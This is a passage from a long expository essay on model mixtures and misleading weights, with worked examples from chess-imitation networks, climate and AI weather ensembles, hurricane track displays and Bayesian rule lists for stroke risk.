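where V is the variance of the components' probabilities for that observation, divided by twice the square of the largest of them. For the three rotating experts, the variance is 0.142 and the largest probability 0.9, so V is 0.088. The upper limit falls from 0.838 to 0.750, while the actual log loss is 0.457. Without V, a single component always minimizes the expected limit. With V, it can be better to spread the weight.

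Masegosa objects that SafeBayes has the wrong aim, because he thinks Bayesian mixtures predict poorly under misspecification precisely because their weight gathers around the best single model. He is right if the goal is a low log loss for the mixture. In his own regression example, the models assume less noise than there is, and his method compensates for the missing noise by mixing lines with very different intercepts. That spread doesn't reflect uncertainty about the true intercept. SafeBayes is better for learning the intercept or finding one line that predicts well.

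This change in the meaning of weights is explicit in the predictively oriented posteriors of McLatchie and colleagues, which minimize the log loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty. A component's weight represents the share of the data that it describes best, not the probability that it is true. If one component generates all the data, the two meanings agree in the long run. The weights are hard to compute because there is no direct formula for them. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be calculated at any point.

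Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, use the difference between the two kinds of weights to test for misspecification. They compute both kinds from the same data and compare the resulting predictions. If the predictions agree, the models may well be adequate. If they differ, a mixture describes the data better than any single model does. To judge how large a difference is suspicious, they simulate new data from the fitted model and repeat the comparison.

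Both calculations move a set of parameter values step by step toward a better fit. The Bayesian calculation gives each observation the same weight for every value in the set. The predictively oriented one gives an observation more weight for the values that already assign it a higher probability than the mixture does, so different values can end up fitting different observations.

Repeated simulations take too long for large problems, so Liu and colleagues compare the two sets of weights by eye. They did this for seismic tomography, which reconstructs how fast seismic waves travel underground from when they reach a set of sensors. The comparison showed whether the model had the right sensor positions for the data.

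### What the heaviest models suggest

A reader who saw only the heaviest models in the regression experiment would conclude that Y depends on dozens of inputs, although only four matter, and none matter in the polynomial version. The reader would also expect accurate predictions everywhere, because these models have small values of σ². The mixture has a low log loss because its distribution is narrower at the easy points than at the hard ones, but the reader could not learn this from the listed models, since each has the same variance at both.

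The mixture's point predictions are easier to explain. A weighted average of linear predictions is itself a linear prediction, whose coefficients are the weighted averages of the components' coefficients. A single linear model therefore makes all the same point predictions as the mixture. A reader who saw its coefficients could calculate each prediction and see why it was wrong by comparing them with the correct coefficients. But this model has a constant variance, so it doesn't assign the same probabilities as the mixture.

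An accurate list of components with predictively oriented weights can still mislead someone who reads the weights as degrees of belief. When the fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the Bayesian weights favor the 0.8 hypothesis by a million to one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the coin is heavily biased. The predictively oriented weights are about 0.58 for the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.42 for the 0.2 hypothesis, which gives heads a probability of 0.55. More tosses will only bring both weights closer to one half, but a reader who took them for beliefs would conclude that the coin is certainly biased, that the direction is still in doubt, and that more tosses will settle it.

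## A chess model that outplayed the players it learned from

A model trained to imitate many people also learns a weighted mixture of those people, in which each person's weight is their share of the training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on the games of weak chess players, and two of the networks played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. In the paper's theory, every player has the same weight regardless of how good their moves are or how well they would predict other players' moves, so the weights are not posterior probabilities.

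In the paper, "transcendence" means that a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. The effect was already known from Maia, a family of networks that *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced in 2020 to predict human chess moves. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, and that this observation inspired their work. They describe their study as the first systematic study of the effect.

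### Rating caps and temperatures

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, where an average player is rated around 1500. For each network, they kept only the games of players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks, called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never received the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, Zhang and colleagues had each play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

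The networks' strength depends on the sampling temperature τ, which controls how a model turns its probabilities into a move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigned to that move. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the move with the highest probability. The paper's theory uses a slightly different formula with the same limit.

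Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a rating nearer 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 and used Stockfish to judge the quality of the moves the model would make in the same positions at other temperatures.

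| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's best move | Plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

An average gain of 2.15 percentage points can add up over a game, because the network made about 38 moves in each one. In most positions the temperature made little difference, but in a few it added more than five points. One would expect this unevenness if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose their games through occasional blunders.

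The exact ratings should be treated with some caution because Zhang and colleagues compared a rating earned against Stockfish with a cap on ratings earned against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that another chess transformer's rating differs by some 600 points depending on whether it plays humans or engines. Zhang and colleagues first calibrated Stockfish on Lichess, but against Maia networks rather than human players. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable because the model faced the same opponents at each temperature.

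### Why faithful imitation is not enough

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the average of the players' move probabilities. Suppose that there are k players, that player i makes move y with probability fᵢ(y), and that the move earns a reward r(y). Sampling from the average then earns

Σ r(y) × (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y) = (1/k) Σ (expected reward of player i)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 amounts to choosing a player at random and copying their move, as the Gibbs algorithm does with hypotheses. The model's expected score is then an average of the players' expected scores, so it does no better than the best player.

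The proof assumes a fixed set of positions and a reward for each move. Results can differ over whole games. If one player always survives the opening but loses the endgame, and another always wins the endgame but never survives the opening, neither ever wins. Someone who copies one of them at random in the opening, and chooses again at random for the endgame, wins a quarter of the time. A perfect imitator of whole games would never win, because it would copy the same player in the endgame as in the opening. ChessFormer sees all the earlier moves, so it may adjust its predictions to the kind of player who would have made them. This would favor players whose moves resemble those in the game so far, whether or not they are good. Zhang and colleagues leave Bayesian weighting to future work.

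### A position in which everyone prefers a blunder

Suppose that White's queen is under attack. Retreating it to d2 is a good move, but there are also three tempting captures, with the bishop, the knight and the rook, and each of them loses the queen. Three players have these probabilities:

| | Queen to d2 | Bishop captures | Knight captures | Rook captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
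| Player B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Player C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Equal mixture | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each player's most likely move is a blunder, but the mixture's most likely move is the retreat, like y in the first section's example. At a temperature of 1, the model retreats 40% of the time, as often as each player does. Lowering the temperature raises the retreat's probability to 57% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 99.7% at 0.1.

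The averaging has to come before the sharpening. If each player always made their own favorite move, an imitator would learn to give each capture a probability of 1/3 and the retreat none, and no temperature could bring the retreat back. Zhang and colleagues call the low-temperature choice a majority vote, but it adds up probabilities and does not count favorites. Counting favorites would give one vote to each blunder. (The vote among the rotating experts was easier, because two of the three already favored the right answer.)

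The retreat remains the mixture's top move if only two of the players share a blunder. If A and B both preferred the bishop capture, the mixture would give it 0.35, still less than the retreat's 0.40. If all three preferred it, the mixture would give it 0.50, and the model would blunder every time at a low temperature. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) compares playing against Maia 1100 to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out, but adds that Maia still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, so many blunders are not unique to one player. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of over a million positions in which a later version, Maia-2, ranks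 a blunder first when imitating the weakest players and the best move first when imitating stronger ones.

ChessFormer also only approximates a vote on moves, because it writes one character at a time and the temperature applies to each character. In chess notation, queen moves begin with Q and knight moves with N. If all three blunders in the example were knight moves, N would have a probability of 0.60 and Q 0.40. At a low temperature, the network would write N and then have to choose one of the blunders.

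### Conditions and the test of diversity

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from the mixture at a low enough temperature outperforms every expert if and only if always choosing the mixture's top pick does. They then give two cases in which choosing the top pick outperforms every expert.

The first case needs only one expert, who sometimes plays the best move and sometimes picks a legal move at random. With 30 legal moves and random play half the time, the best move has a probability of about 0.52 and every other move about 0.02. A model that learns these probabilities and always plays the most probable move will therefore always play the best one, and so outplay the expert it learned from.

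In the second case, each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and randomly in all the others. With ten equally weighted experts and 30 possible moves, the mixture gives the best move a probability of 0.13 and every other move 0.03. If all kinds of position are equally common, each expert finds the best move 13% of the time, while the mixture's top pick is always the best move. This result depends on the experts choosing randomly in positions they don't understand. If the nine who don't understand a position all chose the same bad move, the mixture would give that move a probability of 0.9.

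Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data were not diverse enough. They think that a player rated 1000 plays much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. To test this, they measured the entropy of the moves in each data set, which is high when players choose many different moves in the same position. They divided it by the maximum possible for the number of legal moves, and used only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

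This agrees with their explanation but is weak support for it. There are only three caps, and most middle-game positions occur just once, so the measurement leaves out many positions where a blunder is likely. Entropy also doesn't depend on which moves are good. If the table's mixture gave 0.40 to a capture and 0.20 to the retreat, its entropy would be the same, but its top pick would lose the queen. The explanation depends on whether the errors are scattered, and the paper controls this directly only in a simulation. Five artificial experts label points using noisy copies of a correct rule, and a model trained on their labels beats the best of them when the noise is large and the temperature is low. The paper also reports that several language models answer reading questions better at lower temperatures, but it doesn't compare those models with the people who wrote their training data.

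### Other ways to surpass the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the cancelling of errors skill denoising. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, they distinguish it from two other mechanisms, skill selection and skill generalization. To study all three, they invented a large network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked the models to complete the facts.

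In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the false answers were spread over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

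Skill selection works even when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, provided that the experts write about it more. In the chess theory, each player had the same weight in every position, but here an expert's weight depends on the question. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, each is right half the time overall. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field, a model that samples faithfully is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so it beats both of them without changing the temperature. If each wrote only 20% of the texts in their own field, the model would be right 26% of the time. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that faithful imitation can beat both only if, on average, each has more weight where they are better. In their experiments, a model trained on experts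 who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

These weights reflect who writes about a subject, not who has been right about it, so they aren't posterior probabilities either. Like the input-dependent weights of hierarchical stacking, though, they help a reader understand an answer, for example by showing that an answer about law comes from the lawyers.

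Skill generalization produces answers that no expert could give. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but no expert knows both facts, so none can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 combinations of two facts that the same expert knew. On combinations that no expert knew, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it first wrote down the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60%. Writing it down turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is a fact that at least one expert knows.

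Averaging can't explain this third mechanism, because a mixture gives no probability to an answer that all its components rule out. Such an answer comes from how the network generalizes, which Abreu and colleagues attribute to a bias toward simple solutions over memorizing every combination. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives a purer example, in which a network is given five integers and infers a combination of operations that never occurred in its training data. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this for ChessFormer. They describe its improvement as "just denoising of errors".

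Errors can also cancel without a low temperature. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that in linear regression a student can have a smaller error than the teacher it imitates. The student copies the teacher where the signal is strong and filters out most of the teacher's noise elsewhere. Limits on what a model can fit may therefore remove some errors during training.

### "Most players saw this move as reasonable"

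This sentence is a natural explanation of the retreat to d2, and it is true in the example, since every player gives the move 0.40. But it is also true when all three players prefer the bishop capture, and then the model captures. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would also have to know that the players preferred different moves over the retreat. "Everyone considered the retreat, and they disagreed about what was better" gives the right answer in both cases.

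The original sentence may be false even when the mixture is the same. Suppose that 40% of players always retreat, and the other 60% never consider retreating and are divided equally among the three captures. The mixture still gives 0.40 to the retreat and 0.20 to each capture, although most players would never retreat. The training data usually contain one move by one person in each position, so they can't show which description of the players is correct. Most positions in the middle of a game are unique, and the data may contain no move from them at all. There, "most players" can only refer to what the network predicts players would do, based on positions it treats as similar.

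The explanation also leaves out the chess reasons for a move. In one position from the paper, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook moves to e4. ChessFormer converges on that move as the temperature falls. The pin explains why the move is good, and someone who understands the pin can tell that the move would be unnecessary without it. A list of players with their probabilities doesn't include the pin, even if every player moved the rook because of it.

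The network may contain some of this missing information. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, with little difference between when Maia-2 was imitating weak players and when it was imitating strong ones. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal states into moves, to choose the best move. When Maia-2 was imitating players rated below 1200, this raised its share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in the positions the researchers had collected. "Players at this level would capture here" correctly explains Maia-2's blunder but omits that the network's internal states also register the threat. Maia-2 may have acquired this knowledge from the strong players' games in its training data, whereas ChessFormer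 1000 was trained only on weak players' games.

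## Averages in climate and weather forecasting that no model produces

Climate scientists usually average their models' outputs, and the result can be a state of the climate that no model produces. This average is the mean of a mixture, which contains less information than the full mixture. If half of the models predict 20 mm of rain for a town and the other half predict none, an equally weighted mixture gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The mean is 10 mm, an amount to which the mixture gives zero probability.

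A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how temperature, wind, moisture and other quantities change in each. Research centers run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). According to *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026), CMIP now offers more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. To form a multi-model mean, scientists put every model's output on a common grid and average the values in each cell, usually with equal weights. Such averages are standard in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

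Models given equal weight may still differ in quality. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, found almost no correlation between how well a model reproduced present temperatures and how much future warming it projected. Weighting models by this fit would therefore hardly change the projected warming. Equal weighting also favors some centers, since a center that submits two versions of one model counts twice.

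### How closely the average matches the observed climate

Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux (2008), in *Performance metrics for climate models*, compared 22 models with observations of 22 variables, including rainfall, cloud cover and winds, for the years 1980 to 1999. Their measure was the root-mean-square error:

error = √(average over all cells and months of (simulated value − observed value)²)

Larger grid cells and longer months count for more in the error. For each variable, the median model's error served as the typical error, and every other error was expressed as a percentage above or below it. The multi-model mean had a smaller error than the typical model for almost every variable, and a smaller error than any single model for most of them. No model was above average in every respect, and a model's rank usually changed by several places from one variable to the next.

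The clearest exception was temperature at a pressure of 200 hPa, about 12 km up. Most models were too cold there at high latitudes in summer, so their mean was too cold as well. Several models had noticeably smaller errors than the mean, especially one from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory that had reduced this cold bias.

Reichler and Kim (2008) gave each model a single score. They squared its error in every grid cell, divided by the observed year-to-year variance there, and averaged over the globe. They then rescaled the result so that the newest generation of models averaged 1, and averaged over 14 variables. Across three generations of models, the multi-model mean usually beat every member. The newest generation's mean scored nearly as well as a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a model with measurements. Reichler and Kim later published a *Corrigendum*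 with a new version of the figure showing these scores, because they had made an error in processing the data.

Katzenberger and colleagues report that many studies, including these two, have found this advantage, but that it isn't universal. A single model can do better than the average when only a few models represent some process well, or when most models share a fault. Such faults remain common. Brunner, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of simulating global temperature patterns with coupled global climate models*, tested 176 models against ten observation-based datasets and found errors in the northern North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean that have persisted across generations of models. The median model's temperatures fell within the range of the ten datasets over 25% of the Earth's surface in an early generation and 36% in CMIP6, the latest one they tested. The best CMIP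 model reached 49%, and a new model with a grid of a few kilometers reached 60%. Brunner and colleagues argue that developers should aim to improve the best models instead of the multi-model mean, which hides how much the models differ.

### Two explanations for the average's success

Some of the mean's advantage is mathematically guaranteed. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published for neural networks implies that the mean's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors, whatever the observations are. As the blog post *why multi model mean is so good* (2010) points out, the mean of models of the Earth's climate is a better estimate even of the climate of Mars than those models are on average. The identity doesn't explain why the mean often beats every member.

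The older explanation for the mean's skill is that the models' errors cancel. The IPCC (2007) expected the mean to do better than individual models to the extent that their errors are independent. Pincus, Batstone and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the present-day simulation of clouds, precipitation, and radiation in climate models*, attributed the mean's skill mainly to errors that lie on both sides of the observations. If the errors were fully independent, the mean's error would be a single model's error divided by the square root of the number of models, or 21% of a single model's error for 22 models.

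Knutti and colleagues found much less cancellation for surface temperature. If every model has an error of size σ and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean of k models has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.3, averaging five models reduces the error to 66% of σ and averaging ten reduces it to 61%, but no number of models can reduce it below 55%. In the real ensemble, the error similarly fell considerably up to about five models and barely changed after ten, and more than half of it would have remained with infinitely many models of the same quality. The average of the few models that were best at temperature beat the average of all of them, although Knutti and colleagues chose those models using the same observations they tested the averages against.

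Averaging can cancel some of the models' error even when every model is too high. In the blog post's example, the true values of two variables are 0 and 0, one model gives 1 and 3, and the other gives 3 and 1. Each model has a squared error of 1 + 9 = 10, while their mean, 2 and 2, has a squared error of only 4 + 4 = 8. Averaging leaves the bias of 2 that the models share but cancels their opposite deviations from it.

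Rougier (2016), in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, makes this argument general. Suppose that each of k models has its own overall bias, plus independent local errors with a variance of σ². Over many cells, the squared errors approach

- for model i: (bias of model i)² + σ²
- for the mean: (average bias)² + σ²/k

If 42 models with σ = 1 each have a bias of 0.5, every model has a squared error of 1.25 and their mean has one of 0.27, although none of the bias cancels. If half of the models instead have no bias and half have a bias of 3, the mean's squared error is 2.27, compared with 1.00 for each of the 21 unbiased models. Rougier concludes that the mean should beat every model if the biases are small compared with the local errors, which is plausible if developers tune their models mainly to remove overall bias. He assumes that the local errors are independent across models, but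 the results for temperature show that they are partly shared.

Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality*, offers a geometric explanation. A map with thousands of cells is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Assume that the observed map and the simulated maps are independent draws from the same distribution. In a space with many dimensions, three things follow:

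1. Every draw lies at nearly the same distance d from the center of the distribution.
2. The directions from the center to any two draws are nearly at right angles.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between a model and the observations is therefore close to √(d² + d²), or 1.41d.

The models are all about equally far from the observations, but the mean of many models lies near the center, so it is about 29% closer to the observations than any of them. In *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data* (Christiansen, 2021), maps of monthly temperature from 45 models fit this pattern on average. The typical distance was 3.66 K between two models and 2.57 K between a model and the mean, a ratio of 1.42, though individual distances varied a good deal.

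The number of cells overstates the number of dimensions, because neighboring cells have similar temperatures. Christiansen puts the effective number at around 25 to 100 for most climate data, but the blog post *because the stakes are so low* (2018) argues that it is only about 3 to 11 for ensembles of climate models. If the distribution is normal with the same spread in every direction, a randomly chosen model has about a 23% chance of being closer to the observations than the exact center in 3 dimensions, 6% in 11 and 1% in 25. The expected number of models closer than the center, out of 20, is then 4.5, 1.3 and 0.2. With few dimensions, geometry explains why the mean is better than most models but not why it is so often better than all of them.

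The two explanations overlap. If the observations lay at the center of the models, the models' errors would be uncorrelated and would cancel almost completely. If the observations are another draw, every model's error includes the observations' own distance from the center. Averaging cancels the models' own deviations but not this shared part. The shared part makes up half of the squared error, so the correlation between two models' errors is 1/2. Christiansen reports that many studies have found correlations close to this value. With ρ = 1/2, the formula for correlated errors also gives a limit of 71% of σ, the same 29% reduction that the geometric explanation gives.

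### One storm in two towns

Suppose two forecasts agree that a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns but disagree about which. Each is right with probability 1/2.

| Forecast | Rain in town A | Rain in town B | Squared error if A is hit | Squared error if B is hit | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Second | 0 | 20 | 800 | 0 | 400 |
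| Average | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The average has the lowest expected error, but it is certain to be wrong in both towns. If 20 forecasts each placed the storm in a different town, the average would be 1 mm in each town. If a town floods at 15 mm, the average of the two forecasts shows no flood, while the mixture gives each town a 0.5 probability of flooding and makes it certain that one of them will flood.

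The table also shows why squared error favors smooth forecasts. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town makes two errors, predicting rain that didn't fall and missing rain that did, while a forecast of no rain makes only the second. Rougier notes that weather forecasters call this the "double penalty", and that it can make a detailed forecast score worse than a coarse one. He doubts that it explains much of the result for climate models, because the observations and the models' long-term averages are already smooth. Gleckler and colleagues also thought that smoothing might contribute but was almost certainly not the full explanation.

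Even for climate, averaging can remove large changes that almost every model predicts. Knutti and colleagues compared models' projections of how rainfall changes for each degree of global warming. In almost every model, some land areas lose more than 15% of their annual rainfall per degree, but no area does in the multi-model mean. The models put the driest areas in different places, and some disagree about whether a region gets wetter or drier. If one of the models were right and nobody knew which, the expected size of the change would be about 50% larger than in the mean. Plants can't survive beyond certain limits, so someone who plans with the mean could miss the changes that matter most.

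The average can also violate physical laws that every model satisfies. Knutti and colleagues point out that if two quantities have a curved relationship, their averages generally won't satisfy it. Suppose one model has saturated air at 15 °C and another has saturated air at 25 °C. Their vapor pressures are 17.0 and 31.7 hPa, which average 24.4 hPa. But at the average temperature of 20 °C, saturated air has a vapor pressure of 23.4 hPa, so the averaged air holds 4% more water vapor than the saturation limit. For this reason, Rougier considers the mean less suitable as an input for regional models and risk assessments.

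Averaging also smooths out changes over time. The models produce El Niño events, the irregular warmings of the tropical Pacific, in different years, so the average combines one model's warm year with another's cold one. Gleckler and colleagues therefore left the mean out of their comparison of variability, noting that it varies unrealistically little and would vary even less with more models.

### Blur in AI weather models

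A single neural network can produce the same kind of average. Its training data contain many days on which the weather looked much the same and then developed differently. If town A gets 20 mm of rain from a storm half of the time and none otherwise, a forecast of c mm has an expected squared error of (c − 10)² + 100. This error is smallest at c = 10, so training on squared error pushes the network toward forecasting 10 mm. The network averages over the possible futures without ever representing them separately.

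GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, learned in this way from about four decades of weather data. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves physical equations. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective encourages the model to blur its forecasts when the future is uncertain. Part of its advantage may therefore come from this blurring, which lowers squared error.

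GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues presented in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), forecasts one possible future at a time. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the most recent weather, until it has a detailed global state for 12 hours later. It then repeats the process from that state, up to 15 days ahead. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so one run might put the storm in town A and another in town B, each at full strength.

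A score for such ensembles has to reward them for covering the possibilities. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance between a member and the actual value) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

In town A, an ensemble with half of its members at 20 mm and half at 0 mm is on average 10 mm from the actual value, whether or not the storm comes. Two members drawn at random are also 10 mm apart on average, and subtracting half that distance gives a score of 10 − 5 = 5. A blurred forecast of 10 mm always scores 10. A confident forecast of a storm scores 0 or 20, averaging 10, so the blurred forecast no longer has the advantage it had under squared error.

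By this score, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Google reported in November 2025 that its successor, WeatherNext 2, beat the previous version on 99.9% of variables and lead times. ECMWF has run its own AI ensemble since July 2025 and reports gains of up to 20% over its physics-based one.

CRPS is calculated separately for each place, so a good score doesn't prove the individual forecasts are realistic. An ensemble in which half the members forecast 20 mm for both towns and half forecast none for either would also score 5 in each town, even though there is only one storm. Detecting this fault requires scoring combinations of places, such as the total rainfall over a region.

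### Storylines

If the average describes a state that can't occur, forecasters can instead present a few possible states. Knutti and colleagues suggest that showing a few illustrative models as plausible outcomes, without probabilities, may sometimes be a useful way to test a policy. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues developed this idea in *Storylines: an alternative approach to representing uncertainty in physical aspects of climate change* (2018). They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future events or pathways. They assign it no prior probability and emphasize what drives the events and how plausible those drivers are.

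Shepherd and colleagues give four arguments for storylines. People respond to risk more readily when they can picture an event than when they see a probability. Planners can start from a weak point, such as a reservoir, and work backward to the weather that would overwhelm it. Once a storyline fixes the large-scale conditions, scientists can study the local effects with detailed regional models. And asking what is plausible, instead of most likely, guards against false precision and surprises.

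*Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment* (Zappa and Shepherd, 2017) shows how to construct storylines. Models disagree about how much winter rainfall the Mediterranean will lose. Zappa and Shepherd traced much of the disagreement to how much faster the upper tropical atmosphere warms than the global average, how much faster the Arctic does, and whether the ring of winds in the polar stratosphere strengthens. For the same global warming, the Mediterranean dries most when the upper tropical atmosphere warms strongly and the polar winds strengthen.

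Unlike a list of models and their rainfall totals, this kind of explanation shows why the models disagree and which observations would favor one storyline over another. But it explains a possible outcome rather than the average. Suppose that one storyline has 30% less rain, another has 6% less, and a region can cope with a loss of 20%. The average loss is 18%, which seems manageable, and neither storyline by itself explains that figure. The storylines show the danger of a 30% loss, which the average hides, but without probabilities the region can't tell how much to spend on avoiding that danger.

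Knutti and colleagues warn that people may treat the illustrative models as equally likely even if nobody has said they are, and that a small selection may leave out the extremes.

### Single tracks on a hurricane map

Hurricane forecasts can be used to test how people read individual ensemble members. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that shows where the center of a storm will probably go, and the cone widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain. An alternative is to draw many possible tracks as separate lines.

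*Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (2016), by Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, compared five types of display: three versions of the cone, a single track with no uncertainty shown, and an ensemble of tracks. Each participant saw one type and estimated how much damage the storm would do to an offshore oil platform at various positions. Their estimates depended on the type of display, although the underlying forecast was the same.

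In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017), Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr examined which features of storm forecast displays affect how people interpret them. People who saw a cone tended to read its width as the storm's size, and so to think the storm would grow. People who saw separate tracks had a better sense of where the storm was likely to go, but they could give too much weight to a single track if it ran through the point they were judging.

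Whether a line crosses a given town is largely a matter of chance. Suppose the storm's center has a 2% chance of passing through a town, and a map shows 20 tracks drawn at random. The probability that at least one track crosses the town is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. So among towns with this same risk, about one in three will have a line through it that looks like a direct hit, while residents of the others will see a gap.

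*The powerful influence of marks* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and Thompson, 2020) tested this effect directly. Participants expected more damage at a location when a track crossed it than when none did. Changing the number of tracks on the map reduced the difference somewhat. Explaining what the tracks represented also reduced it but did not eliminate it.

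## Replacing many rule lists by one in stroke prediction

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have a higher risk of stroke, and doctors estimate that risk with scores they can add up by hand. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), Letham, Rudin and colleagues built a mixture of short lists of if-then rules to estimate this risk, then proposed a single list to replace the mixture. They tested both on the same patients, so their results show how much less accurate the single list is.

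### Patients, scores and lists

CHADS₂, the score then in wide use, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. A later version, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds vascular disease, an age of 65 to 74 and female sex. Medical researchers chose these factors largely by hand, and calibrated CHADS₂ on 1,733 patients.

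Letham and colleagues used records from Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. They included every patient who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records both before and after it. Of these 12,586 people, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The possible predictors were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions.

A rule list gives each patient the risk on the first line that applies. One of the lists begins with patients over 60 who have paralysis on one side of the body, and gives them a one-year stroke risk of 58.9%. Among the remaining patients, those with a cerebrovascular disorder, a sign of an earlier stroke, have a risk of 47.8%. Patients who have had a "mini-stroke" are next, at 23.8%. Patients who match none of the first five lines have a risk of 4.6% if they are 70 or younger and 8.7% if they are older. The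 list's predictions are easy to explain. A 75-year-old who matches only the mini-stroke line has a risk of 23.8%, which would be 8.7% without the mini-stroke.

### The posterior over lists

A search first found about 2,200 conditions and pairs of conditions that were common enough in the data to serve as rules. Every ordered list of these rules is a component of the mixture. The prior favors short lists, averaging about three rules, and rules with only one condition.

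Each line of a list works like the coin of unknown bias in the first section, with strokes in place of heads. The same formulas give the line's likelihood and its prediction for the next patient, which again follows Laplace's rule. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the lines gives the likelihood of the whole list.

Suppose that 10 of 20 patients had a stroke. A list with one line for everybody has a likelihood of about 1 in 3.9 million. Adding a rule that splits the patients into two groups of ten, one with eight strokes and the other with two, makes the likelihood 16 times as large. If each group has five strokes instead, the rule halves the original likelihood. A useless rule therefore lowers a list's weight even before the prior penalizes the extra length.

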